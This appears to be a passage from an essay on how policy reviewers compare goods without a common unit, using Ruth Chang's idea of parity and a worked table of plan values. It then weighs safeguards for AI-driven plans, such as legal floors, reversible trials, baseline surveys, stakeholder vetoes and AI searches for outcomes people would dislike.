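Reviewers who remember all four goods still have to weigh them against money, infections and deaths. The philosopher Ruth Chang (not the Chang who led the hotel experiments) distinguishes two ideas that people often confuse. Two goods are *incommensurable* if no common unit measures both, and *incomparable* if they can't be compared at all. Goods without a common unit may still be comparable. No common unit measures the creativity of Mozart and Michelangelo, yet Mozart was plainly more creative than a talentless painter. If that painter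 improved in small steps until he was as good as Michelangelo, it would be odd if one small step made him impossible to compare with Mozart. Chang concludes that two things can be "on a par", meaning they can be compared even though neither is better and they are not equal.

A reviewer can therefore say without any unit that ending all family visits for good is worse than one extra week of colds. A little algebra shows what to do in closer cases. Let *m* be the change a plan makes to the things that have indicators, and *r* the change it makes to relationships. The plan's value is

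*m* + *wr*,

where *w* is the worth of one unit of *r*. (The units of *r* are rough, and serve only for illustration.) Suppose the reviewers can't agree on *w* but are all sure that it lies between 0.5 and 2.

| Plan | *m* | *r* | Value if *w* = 0.5 | Value if *w* = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +4 | −3 | +2.5 | −2 |
| A, slightly improved | +4.5 | −3 | +3 | −1.5 |
| B | +1 | −3 | −0.5 | −5 |

Plan B is worse than doing nothing at every weight, so the reviewers can reject it without settling *w*. Plan A is better than doing nothing at some weights and worse at others, and improving it slightly doesn't change that, as Raz's £10 test would lead one to expect. As Dalrymple describes his bargaining solver, it calculates each policy's utility to each stakeholder. It would therefore have to use a single *w*, and would give a definite answer on plan A when the reviewers have none. He already represents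 uncertainty about facts as a range of probabilities, so a range of weights might suit his methods.

Other philosophers, including John Broome, think that such cases involve vagueness and not a separate relation of parity. Reviewers would face the same table either way. Chang suggests that when reasons don't settle a choice, people can commit to one option and so make it the right one for them. That suits someone choosing between two careers, but a panel can't very well commit care-home residents to a life with fewer visits. This is a reason to let the people who would live with plans like A decide on them.

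### Safeguards and their gaps

A floor, such as England's duty to allow visits, works best for relationships and for the worst insults to dignity, because a rule can name the acts involved. A rule can also reserve certain decisions for the person concerned. A floor for meaning would be hard to write. A law could keep some jobs for people even when machines do them better, but a job that exists only so that somebody can have it may not be worth loving, in Wolf's sense.

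Break-even analysis gave a clear answer when the threshold was five cents a visit. But it can't help with a good that nobody has thought of, and it requires some idea of how many people would lose that good.

Reversible trials, like the one in 26 Dutch nursing homes, reveal harm that appears quickly. A one-year trial of the national assistant would probably go well, since people would still remember how to choose a pension and could take over again. After twenty years they might have forgotten how. Such trials are therefore most likely to mislead when a plan threatens autonomy or meaning, the two goods at the top of the ranking.

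Early records would help reviewers detect slow losses. A government that surveys people about meaning and control over their lives before it adopts a plan can compare the answers with those given ten years later, as Connecticut's records allowed for depression. The comparison fails if people's expectations have fallen in the meantime. Records of what people do, like the library loans in Marienthal, are less likely to mislead in this way, but somebody has to guess in advance which ones to keep.

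Reviewers could also give certain people the power to stop a plan because it feels wrong to them, as OpenAI promised to do after its testers found the April model slightly off. Some of these people should be ones who would live under the plan. They can object to the loss of something no one has named, which few other safeguards could catch. But outsiders can't easily tell well-founded unease from prejudice, and testers who have adopted the score as their own aim will feel no unease.

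In Dalrymple's draft, some of the AI services would also search for outcomes that satisfy everything people have asked for so far but that people would hate. Stakeholders who were shown the town where nobody needs anyone might realise what they had left out and add it before approving anything. The search would use the planner's skill at finding extreme cases to help the reviewers. It would work only if the services can guess what people would hate and people can still recognise the loss when they see it described.
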